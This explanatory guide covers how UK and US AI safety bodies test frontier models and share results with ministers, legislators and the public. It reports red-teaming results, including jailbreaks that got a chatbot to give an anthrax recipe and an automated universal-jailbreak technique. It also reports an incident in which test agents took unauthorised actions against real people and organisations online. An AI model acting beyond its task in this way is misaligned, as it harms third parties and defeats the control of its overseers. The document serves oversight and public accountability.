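# How a government AI safety body can brief legislators and publish information on AI progress

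## What AI safety bodies know and who needs to know it

An AI safety body is a government organisation that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks, whether or not it also has the power to regulate them. It focuses mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and often tests them before the public can use them. Its staff therefore learn things that ministers, legislators and voters do not know. They can share that knowledge through closed briefings, published letters, evidence to parliamentary committees, regular bulletins, reports on what models can do, and dashboards (web pages that show a few regularly updated measurements).

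### The British and American bodies

Rishi Sunak's government turned a four-month-old taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute was to test new types of frontier AI before and after release, for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The remit narrowed in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, its parent department at the time, explained in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on security: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, and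 child sexual abuse material.

AISI has money and staff but no regulatory power. It cannot make a company hand over a model or stop a release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October 2026 that AISI's access before release depends on voluntary agreements with developers. A month earlier, AISI had acknowledged that nobody outside the United States had access to one new Anthropic model. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column of September 2026, put AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100.

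The American body began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so anyone looking for its work has to search under all three. Its mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has six parts:

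- to write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry with voluntary standards
- to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons
- to assess American and rival systems, and the state of international competition
- to look for backdoors and foreign influence in rivals' systems
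- to coordinate testing with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies
- to represent American interests abroad against regulation that the government considers burdensome

This body cannot compel anyone either. By May 2026 it had agreements with all five major American frontier developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but it had no permanent legal standing. Members of Congress had drafted bills to provide it but had passed none. Its allocation of about $10 million a year is roughly an eighth of AISI's, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Who controls it can also change quickly. In October 2026 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials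 out of the Commerce Department to report to White House officials.

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Informing other people is an explicit purpose for the AI Security Institute (AISI) and only an implied one for its American counterpart. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists "state awareness" as the first of three routes to impact, which means sharing findings with policymakers so that they can intervene well. The other two are turning findings into international standards and helping developers fix their models. The listed recipients are the rest of the British government, the American government, national security partners, and other governments and their institutes. Parliament is not on that list, and the American body's six tasks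 do not mention Congress. As far as these two documents go, briefing legislators is optional for both bodies.

### How an evaluation yields a result

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Suppose a team worries that a model could help someone break into a company's network. The team lists the skills an intruder would need and turns each into tasks whose outcome it can check, such as recovering a password or copying a file off a simulated server. It gives the model a computer and lets it try every task many times, because the same model may succeed at one attempt and fail at the next. A program, a human expert or a second AI model marks each attempt. If the model succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts, its success rate is 60 per cent. With only 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 39 and 78 per cent, so a ten-point difference between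 two models may be due to chance.

AISI's research agenda describes more than 80 automated evaluations for cyber skills alone, the hardest of which are at roughly professional level. Automated tests are quick to run before a release, but AISI found that they often miss the upper limit of what a model can do. It therefore adds "expert probing", in which cybersecurity and AI specialists work with the model directly to find out how little human help it needs to finish a task. Other evaluations test how models behave. To study criminal misuse, AISI and other parts of government wrote requests for help with crimes, reworded them to make a much larger set, put them to several models, and had a language model sort the replies into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusal.

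Passing a capability test is stronger evidence than failing one. A model that completes the task can do it, but a model that fails has only failed with the tools, instructions and effort the testers used, and a more determined user may get further. A refusal would also hide what a model can do, so developers frequently give CAISI, the American agency, versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

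A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. A human baseline, which is the score or time people achieve on the same tasks, gives readers a measure of that difficulty. For example, The New York Times described an AISI test that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which takes a skilled human hacker about 20 hours and which models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete much faster. Legislators with no knowledge of computer networks can still understand 20 hours of a specialist's work.

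Time horizons extend the idea to a whole range of tasks. Testers collect tasks of different lengths, measured by how long skilled people take to do them, and record how often the model completes tasks of each length. Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of the tasks that take a person twenty minutes, half of those that take an hour, and 15 per cent of those that take four hours. Its time horizon is one hour at 50 per cent success and twenty minutes at 80 per cent, so a briefing that gives a horizon without its success rate is incomplete. The hour is the time a person takes, though people misread it as the time the model takes. The model may need only four minutes for a one-hour task, and it will still fail at half of such tasks.

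The doubling time is the time in which such a quantity doubles. If the horizon grows from h₁ to h₂ over a period t, the doubling time is

d = t × ln 2 / ln(h₂/h₁)

Growth from 15 minutes to two hours in 24 months is an eightfold increase, or three doublings, which gives a doubling time of eight months. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the same figure for some cyber tasks in December 2025. Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in extrapolations. Over two years, a one-hour horizon grows to eight hours, a working day, if it doubles every eight months, but to 64 hours, more than a week and a half of work, if it doubles every four. Anyone who quotes a doubling time to a minister should also give the period over which it held.

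### Who lacks what

The developer knows the most, because it has the training data, its own internal tests and models that nobody outside the company has seen. The safety body comes next. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models. They may, however, have access to a model before anyone else in government has heard of it. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it withheld the model from general release because it feared what the model could do to computer networks. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Outsiders often wait longer to learn what a safety body knows. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, and outsiders can hardly ask for test results on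 a model they do not know exists.

Ministers, civil servants, legislators and the public each need something different from these results.

A minister may have to decide within days whether to call the developer, warn banks and hospitals, bring colleagues together, or wait. The safety body can help by giving its judgement, saying how sure it is, and naming the date after which putting off the decision amounts to making one. In November 2026 AISI briefed the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, by letter on the growing risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* recorded that he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and asked AISI to publish the letter.

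Civil servants have to plan ahead, so the rate of change matters more to them than any single result. Britain's central service for finding weaknesses in government computer systems had cut the time to fix one from 50 days to eight, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in a speech reported in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Whether eight days is fast enough depends on how quickly attackers' tools improve, and AISI measures something close to that. An official whose procurement takes two years has to buy for the models that will exist when it ends. If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every eight months, those models will handle tasks eight times as long as today's.

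Legislators scrutinise ministers and make law, so they need to know what ministers knew and when. They also need to know enough about the method behind a finding to judge whether it supports what a minister claims. At present they may learn of important facts from the press. In September 2026 the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in the Commons about Anthropic withholding its latest model from AISI. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* shows that his question was based on a Financial Times report. American legislators had a similar difficulty with testing procedures. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared the next month.

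The public needs a general understanding of what AI systems can do, how fast that is changing and how much experts disagree, because people who will never read an evaluation still vote, choose careers and decide whether to trust a chatbot with a medical question.

### The case for measuring AI in public

Two years before AISI existed, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued that governments should collect such information routinely. Jess Whittlestone was at Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic, a company that government measurement would cover. They pointed out that governments already used inflation figures to guide economic policy and traffic counts to guide road-building. For AI, governments were convening experts whenever something alarming happened, which was slow and unsystematic. Yet the field was already producing plenty of public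 data, including papers, test results and computing costs, which someone in government only had to gather.

Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, which is collecting information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is measuring repeatedly so that changes become visible. Their example was facial recognition. In 2018 an academic project called Gender Shades tested commercial systems once and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The following year NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found large demographic differences. Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results.

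In "Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development" (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark asked governments to watch AI systems in use for harm, to follow activity and progress in research, and to assess how mature AI was in areas that mattered to policy, including security. Governments could then compare progress across areas. If AI for attacking computers was advancing faster than AI for defending them, for example, a government could fund defensive work. Whittlestone and Clark wanted the core of the monitoring done inside government, to keep it close to policy and to train civil servants who understood the technology. Governments would mostly look at what any customer could see, though some security work would rely on classified data or confidential exchanges with industry.

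They predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the lack of measurement, and private interests would pay for measurement that suited them. They also predicted that the gap between what governments and companies knew would widen until some surprise led to rushed legislation.

Two years later, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies the effects of data and AI on society, published *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023). It kept the same definitions and inflation analogy, and sorted what a government might collect into five groups: inputs to AI, such as computing power and data; facts about the models; developers' processes, including their tests; outcomes, such as numbers of users and accidents; and wider side effects, such as energy use. OpenAI had just published a technical report on GPT-4 that omitted the model's size, its training data and the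 computing power behind it. *Keeping an eye on AI* went further than Whittlestone and Clark on access, concluding that the state could not depend on what companies chose to disclose. It proposed that the British government immediately begin three pilot projects: a public repository of harms and failures, regular data on the use of computing power, and a request that leading developers tell the government when they begin a large training run.

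The Ada Lovelace Institute was also more sceptical about the test scores. A high score may not carry over to other tasks if the test questions were in the training data, and most tests at the time measured accuracy, with little consistent testing for bias or wider social effects. The comparison with inflation is weakest here, because a statistician can price a similar basket of goods for years, whereas an AI test stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Somebody then has to build a new test and explain how it relates to the old one.

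In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the Trump administration, recently asked Congress to make CAISI, among other things, a "frontier analysis unit". The unit would receive voluntary, confidential reports from American companies on where AI is heading and advise on what the intelligence agencies should collect about foreign projects. It would also issue a quarterly report, with a classified annex, to the national security adviser, cabinet secretaries and the leaders of the intelligence and China committees in both houses. The think tank counted 20 to 30 full-time staff at CAISI and $30 million in total funding since CAISI was founded, and it asked for $50–100 million a year.

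The think tank's main evidence is the shortage of electricity for data centres, which it believes a small office could have foreseen by 2022 by extending the trends in computing power. It may be right, but the argument relies on hindsight. An office extending trends in 2022 would have extended many, and the value of its warnings would have depended on how many of its other predictions came true. The proposal also leaves out the public. The think tank's readers are senior officials and a few committee leaders, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted people to be able to decide for themselves whether to trust AI systems.

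Some of what these three asked for now exists. AISI and its American counterpart test the capabilities of frontier models. Whittlestone and Clark had in mind the access an ordinary customer has, but voluntary agreements let both bodies see more than that. AISI also publishes trends. Other parts of the programme have been reversed or have made little progress. Bias, the leading example in 2021, is now outside AISI's remit, and the American think tank wants Congress to bar CAISI from work of that kind. AISI still gets no information about training. On harms, Narayan promised in October 2026 that the government would develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents. Mint's columnist had written in September that OpenAI wanted to report such incidents to the federal government and would have to propose the mechanism itself. The American budget remained at about $10 million. *The Closing Window*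 (2026), published in August, again called for governments to track capabilities, this time through mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of hardware, with protection for whistleblowers. It argues that by the time a developer has built a system, a government must already know that the system should be restrained.

The prediction that AI progress would come as a surprise has held up fairly well, even though some measurement is in place. Burnham said in November 2026 that frontier models were advancing much faster than anyone had expected. So a body that has collected results must still choose how to pass them on. The table compares the six main channels as bodies typically use them. Its entries are rough judgements, and a particular briefing or report may do better or worse.

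| Channel | Main audience | Speed | Secrecy | Chance for others to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | Ministers, or a small group of legislators | Hours to days | High; can include classified or commercial material | Very low; only those in the room can ask questions |
| Published letter | A minister or committee first, then everyone | Days | None for the text, though the evidence behind it may stay private | Moderate; readers can dispute the reasoning but seldom the data |
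| Committee evidence | Legislators, with press and public watching | Weeks, on the committee's timetable | Low, unless the committee sits in private | Good; members can press a weak answer, and a transcript remains |
| Bulletin | A fixed list of officials and legislators | Days after an event, or on a schedule | Medium; depends on the list | Low to moderate; readers can compare old issues with later events |
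| Capability report | Officials, researchers, press | About a week for one model, months for trends | Low, with dangerous details removed | Good if the methods are public, though the test tasks often are not |
| Dashboard | The public, and anyone who needs the current figure | Continuous, if somebody maintains it | Very low | High if the data and the rules for updating are open to download |

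## Deciding what to publish and what to keep private

Before a safety body chooses a channel, it has to decide which parts of a result to release, to whom and when. It can publish the result in full, publish an aggregated version (totals and trends without the details of individual tests), delay publication until a set date or event, share the result with a small group in a closed briefing, or release nothing. Staff should make this choice separately for each detail, so that if one page of a forty-page report would help a criminal, the body can remove that page and publish the rest.

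### Four questions, in order

1. Would the detail help someone do harm? A prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon would. The bare fact that testers found such a prompt helps far less. If the developer can fix the weakness, the body tells the developer at once and delays publication until the fix works. If nobody can fix it, the body publishes an aggregated finding and keeps the method for closed briefings with people who can act on it.
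2. Does an agreement with a developer restrict it? Results on a model that the company has not announced will probably have to wait for the launch. Trade secrets, such as how the company built a safeguard, stay out for good, and the body publishes an aggregated result without them.
3. Has the government classified it? If so, the body can give it only to people with security clearance, in a closed briefing, unless the agency that owns the secret approves an unclassified version. If the agency refuses and no cleared person needs to know, the body releases nothing, and writes down its reason and a date for looking at the decision again.
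4. Does the audience need the detail or only the conclusion? Researchers who want to check a finding need it in full. A minister usually needs the conclusion, the conditions under which it holds, and how sure the testers are.

A body should consider harm first because a detail can be dangerous even if the developer agrees to publication and no agency has classified it. It should consider the audience's needs last because they affect only how it presents a result. For example, it can put the marking scheme for a task in an annex, since a minister may not care about it but an outside researcher who doubts the result will.

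A delay before publication can be very short. No 10 published AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) one day after it was dated.

The name of a model can be a harmful detail too. When AISI's testers got a chatbot to produce a recipe for anthrax in front of a reporter, The New York Times agreed to leave out the chatbot's name for safety reasons. The same article named OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, whose safeguards the team had broken in about six hours to get hacking tips. The difference is probably that anthrax could do more harm, and someone who wanted to make it would learn from the name which chatbot to try.

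AISI also discloses some methods of attack. In February 2026 it presented an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, ways of overriding a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, and reported that the technique worked against the best-defended systems. Publishing such a technique gives attackers some help, but it also lets developers who took no part in the tests check their own defences. Whether publication is worthwhile depends mostly on how quickly defenders can use the information, so a safety body should ask developers about fixes before it sets a publication date.

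### Naming models or leaving them out

AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that for its first two years it had shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies. The report, released in December 2025, aggregated results from those years, and the summary named none of the models. To show that safeguards were improving, AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. It called one "Model B" and stated how much longer an expert needed to break its safeguards against biological misuse than the other system's, without describing the attack.

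This policy let AISI publish a comparison that at least one company would have found embarrassing, without telling criminals which system was easier to break. But a hospital choosing between the two systems could not use the results, and journalists could not ask the weaker company what it had done since. Specialists may also be able to make a fair guess at the names, because only a few companies make leading systems and their release dates are public. In that case, leaving out names withholds information from ordinary readers without doing much to protect the companies.

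AISI's evaluations of single models do name the model. In spring 2026 AISI published evaluations of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. The names help a bank's security team work out which model to watch, roughly who has access to it, and how soon to expect similar ones. A named evaluation also lets outsiders check a developer's own claims. A sceptic could have taken Anthropic's warnings about Mythos for marketing until a government body ran its own tests and reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks.

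Naming the model also has drawbacks. An official finding that a model is unusually good at hacking advertises it to hackers and to customers who want the strongest product. Readers tend to treat evaluations of two named models as a ranking, even when the testers used different tools or allowed different amounts of computing time.

AISI seems to decide whether to name models by the type of publication, naming them in studies of one company's models but not in its general survey. The naming in 2026 was not a change of policy, because AISI had also named models earlier. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In November 2025, three weeks before the anonymous report, AISI posted findings from its tests of three named Claude models. It also names models when the findings are unfavourable, as in September 2026,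 when it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had.

Chinese models are an easier case for CAISI, the American body. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, which found that the model trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. The testers did not need the developer's permission, could not lose access by publishing, and had no launch to wait for. Other researchers can run the same model and challenge the result if they can get comparable tests.

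This policy could bias the public record, because CAISI can publish freely about foreign models but depends on voluntary agreements to see American ones before release. Over several years, most of the documented faults could be in foreign systems, even if every evaluation is accurate. CAISI's mandate also includes assessing the state of international competition, so readers may reasonably wonder whether it would be as quick to publish a result that favours a rival. Putting a second government's name on the report helps, as does reporting the size of a gap along with its direction. In a separate study that month, AISI found that two recent open models performed like closed ones from four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than it had measured through most of 2025. That estimate is less reassuring than "trails", but more useful to an official who has to plan for when anyone can download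 the capability.

### How dependence on developers affects disclosure

AISI needs a developer's consent to test a closed model before release, so ministers have a reason to say little about which companies cooperate. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their public release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models under test or its access to them, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aimed to publish results where it could.

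That answer does not distinguish unannounced models from those already on sale. A company has a good commercial reason to hide the existence of a model it has not announced. But the question was about models already on sale, and for those, secrecy mainly protected any company that had refused to cooperate. AISI had also made part of the answer public seven weeks earlier, when it wrote about testing a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Ministers were willing to give a total, and Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had put the number of models tested since 2023 at more than 30. But when a member asked in February 2026 about AISI's assessment of xAI's Grok, Narayan (2026), in *Grok*, repeated the "running commentary" line.

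By summer the government was naming models when it had good news about access. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to the record in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September the Cabinet Office told LBC that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Refusing to comment protects a secret only if officials refuse every time. Once they have confirmed access to some models, their silence about another suggests that AISI does not have access to it.

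Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The company limited the model to approved partners and, for the first time, did not give AISI one of its models to test before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, addressed this in a letter that month to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". De Zoete also said that AISI had tested Astra before release and that it spoke to Anthropic and other companies daily.

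The sentence about Mythos 5.1 is accurate and careful. It credits the fact to Anthropic and presents AISI as one of many organisations without access. But readers cannot tell whether AISI had asked for the model, who had decided against it, or why. Byrne had reason to want AISI to be more straightforward. On 7 September, in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) had complained that AISI left his committee's July meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when members would be away.

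ITPro gave a fuller explanation, relaying a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. An unnamed American official called this the policy for "every new frontier model". This seems inconsistent with AISI's early access to Astra, unless American testers had finished testing it first. Anthropic said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to a set of American organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

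On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but not the others, so the public still could not tell whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cited a Telegraph report that Washington had changed its position after Narayan lobbied for it. He did not present the arrangement as secure. The Indian Express reported him saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

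American officials face a similar problem with their own companies. Punchbowl News' *AI Next Steps Letter* (May 2026), on national security policy after Mythos, asks what should happen if a company stops sharing information or models with the government for financial or political reasons.

To disclose its access, a safety body could publish two lists every three months, one of released models that it had tested before launch and one of released models that it had requested but not received. Neither list would reveal an unannounced product. Companies might object to the list of refusals, and a minister in the middle of negotiations might prefer to publish nothing, so the body would have to write the lists into its agreements before any dispute arose.

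### The case for secrecy against the case for openness

Supporters of secrecy can argue that it protects safety, candour and continued access. Safety is a strong reason to withhold methods but a weak one to withhold conclusions. Privacy helps candour because a company's engineers will explain a safeguard's flaws more freely, and testers will more readily admit doubts about their own work, if they do not expect to be quoted in a newspaper. That justifies keeping their conversations private, but not withholding the result once the testers have settled on it.

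Losing access is the most serious of these concerns, because a body that has no models to test soon has nothing to disclose. Events between August and October 2026 offer a rough check on whether naming models leads to that loss. On 4 August AISI published a report that named two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for serious misbehaviour. Four weeks later it did not get Mythos 5.1, but it did get Astra from OpenAI, and Politico's sources traced the later restrictions to the White House. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that the European Union's cybersecurity agency also went without Mythos 5.1, receiving only the older Mythos 5. At the end of September AISI published its unfavourable finding on Astra, and two weeks after that Narayan announced the renewed access. These are only a few events, and the companies may have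 complained in private, but they give little support to the idea that a body loses access by naming models, and American policy appears to have mattered more.

The main arguments for openness are that it allows scrutiny, gives everyone the same information and helps correct errors. An American decision in June 2026 shows what happens without scrutiny. According to Senator Gillibrand's office's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security concern that it did not disclose. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The concern turned out to be a narrow jailbreak finding, and the department and the company spent eighteen days privately negotiating a solution. Chatham House's *The US government’s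 latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the ban also covered cyber defenders in partner countries. Nobody outside could judge whether the danger justified the order. Publishing a few lines on how serious the finding was, without the jailbreak method, would have given them some basis for judging.

Unequal knowledge affects governments as well as citizens. Yoo (2026) reported in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* that delegates from several national AI safety institutes met in Seoul after the June order and called for earlier access to American government information before any similar action. In September, prominent American organisations from both left and right asked the Trump administration to publish its AI security framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI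 transparency concerns* (2026).

AISI's disclosure of 4 August is the best recent example of openness about a body's own errors. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Investigators found that AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The team stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI contacted the affected platform and other parties before publishing a week after the discovery, a date that Cyber Daily confirms. It released a public summary with a technical report, which the law firm Pinsent Masons says is 35 pages long.

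AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) includes the counts that readers need. In 10 of 122 test runs with seven models, agents exceeded their task, taking 19 separate actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI also published the number of runs for each model, so readers can calculate that Mythos 5 exceeded its task in 9 of 43 runs (about 21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3 per cent). The report also gives a reason to distrust this comparison, which is that the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused what it had left behind.

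AISI also disclosed its own part in what happened. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. Some task instructions contained mistakes that made the intended solution look impossible, and nobody had set up monitoring of the tests as they ran. AISI said it did not yet know how likely such behaviour was elsewhere, or when the agents had understood that they were acting in the real world. It planned an outside review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In October it published updates on its security changes and why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

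A published report lets people check a minister's claims. Without AISI's report, Narayan's summary would have been the only version available. He told The Indian Express that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly". AISI did stop the agents quickly once it noticed them, but by its own account the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. Narayan also stressed that the actions had failed. AISI agreed, but added that in several cases they had nearly succeeded and had failed only because a person was alert.

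Waiting for a complete explanation would have delayed publication until late October at the earliest, and other laboratories would have kept running similar tests without the warning. Publishing quickly does mean that early statements may turn out to be wrong. A body can limit this risk by listing what it does not know and returning to the list later.

### One result in three versions

In an invented example, an unreleased model, K, completes AISI's 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack takes a skilled person about 20 hours. With so few attempts, K's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 11 and 60 per cent. The testers had switched off K's safeguards, and nobody was defending the simulated network. Six of the seven failures came at the same step. The developer plans to launch K in three weeks.

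The classified note goes to ministers and security officials who may have to act:

> With its safeguards off, K completed the 32-step network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack would take a skilled person about 20 hours. The network had no defenders. We are fairly confident that K can break into poorly defended networks without expert help, but we do not know how it would do against an active security team. Six of the seven failures came at the same step. We identify that step in the annex and list government systems with the same weakness. K is due to launch in three weeks. Ministers need to decide by Friday whether to warn operators of essential services.

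A legislator in a private meeting hears this:

> A model due for release soon completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The same attack takes a skilled person about 20 hours. We had switched off the model's safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, so the result mainly concerns organisations with weak security. We have told the developer, and we will give you the model's name on the day it launches.

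The public sentence appears at launch:

> With its safeguards switched off, K completed a simulated attack on an undefended company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

The failed step and the list of vulnerable systems stay in the classified note because they would help an attacker. The body withholds the name for now because of its agreement with the developer. The deadline for a decision concerns only ministers. All three versions include the success rate, the human baseline and the two conditions. If a press officer removes "undefended" to save space, readers will think K can break into a well-run bank, which nobody has tested.

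The plan's one weak point is the launch date. The developer may postpone the launch, or release K only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, and then argue that the model is still private. The body should therefore agree in advance on a deadline, say three months after the test, for publishing the sentence with or without the name.

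## Briefing legislators in private

Once a safety body has decided what it can tell legislators, it still has to meet with the right ones and answer their questions. It can do this in a private briefing, a closed meeting where officials inform legislators and can answer questions they would not answer in public.

The New York Times traced AISI's origin to a private briefing at 10 Downing Street in 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security. Sunak announced the institute later that year. However, all three people who briefed him ran companies with a commercial interest in AI. Legislators hear from the same companies, and a safety body is one of the few other sources that have tested the models before release.

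### Choosing whom to invite

The best first audience is usually a select committee, a cross-party group of members of the UK Parliament that examines a department or subject and takes evidence. Its members already follow the subject and can use what they learn to question a minister. The group is also small enough for a conversation. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the transcript of a July 2026 hearing, lists seven members present.

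Party leaders are a better choice when a result is urgent and very sensitive, because they can commit their parties to a response, but they rarely have time to ask about methods. A session open to all members suits general findings, such as trends. Anything said to several hundred politicians will probably reach the press the same day, so the body should include only what it would be willing to publish. Members' staff need their own briefing, ideally the day before, because they will draft the members' questions and still remember the details a month later.

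Westminster also has informal cross-party groups that anyone can approach about AI. The all-party group on AI offers at least six evidence sessions a year as well as special policy briefings (APPG AI, 2026), and its members include about 30 MPs besides its officers. The group is a convenient audience for published findings but a poor one for confidential findings, because an outside organisation runs its secretariat and its advisory board includes a policy director from Meta, whose models AISI might discuss.

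Burnham told the Commons in September 2026 that colleagues on all sides could join the government's discussion of AI. "The offer is open," LBC quoted him as saying. An open offer mostly attracts members who are already interested, so a safety body should invite members from every party by name.

### Settling clearance and confidentiality

Most British MPs hold no security clearance. Ministers see classified material because of their office, and a government can brief opposition leaders in confidence "on Privy Council terms", as members of the body that formally advises the monarch. The main standing exception is the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies. Its nine members come from both Houses and are bound for life by the Official Secrets Act.

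AISI can therefore give an ordinary select committee only unclassified information. That still leaves a lot to discuss, because many of its secrets are commercial rather than classified, such as the name and launch date of an unreleased model. Keeping those secrets depends largely on trust, since an MP who repeats one in the chamber is immune from legal action. If a committee sits formally in private, a member who leaks the evidence may be in contempt of the House, but at an informal meeting officials can rely on little more than the member's promise to keep the information confidential.

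Members of Congress can see classified information because they are elected, without the background check that officials undergo, but the executive branch still decides who needs to know a particular secret. Members' aides need clearance, so a member may have to attend without the only person in the office who understands the subject. Agencies hold these briefings in secure rooms, where members give up their phones. They can brief a whole chamber, a committee, or only the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in both chambers and the most senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees). In July 2023, the director of national intelligence, the deputy defence secretary and other officials gave the full Senate its first classified briefing on AI.

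Closed briefings leave little public record, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often CAISI or any other agency has briefed Congress since then. They can also mistake a briefing by an outside expert for one by an agency. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, spoke at a closed congressional briefing in September 2026 as an outside expert. He could give members an informed opinion on where AI is heading, but he could not speak for the government or tell them what its testers had found.

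A member of Congress can hear more than a British legislator but may be able to do less with the information. A British committee that learns something unclassified can usually ask a minister about it in public soon afterwards. Unclassified briefings work well for most AI results, because legislators can usually do without the secret details. They work badly when the conclusion itself is secret, for example when testers find that a model can break into a particular government system.

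Before the meeting, officials should send members a short note stating what members may repeat immediately, what they may repeat after the model launches, and the date the restriction ends even if the model never launches. A member who cannot accept those terms can then decline the briefing before learning anything confidential.

### Writing the claims and showing the evidence

Most people remember no more than three or four points from a meeting, so the team should choose those points itself and write them down, each with its evidence, conditions and level of confidence.

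*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to the Commons, reported that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete in AISI's tests had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well above the trend. This claim includes a quantity, a period and a source, but not the success rate that counts as "reliably", which a member would have to ask for. A member who remembered AISI's December 2025 report might also ask why the doubling time was eight months then. Officials should bring up such changes before a member does.

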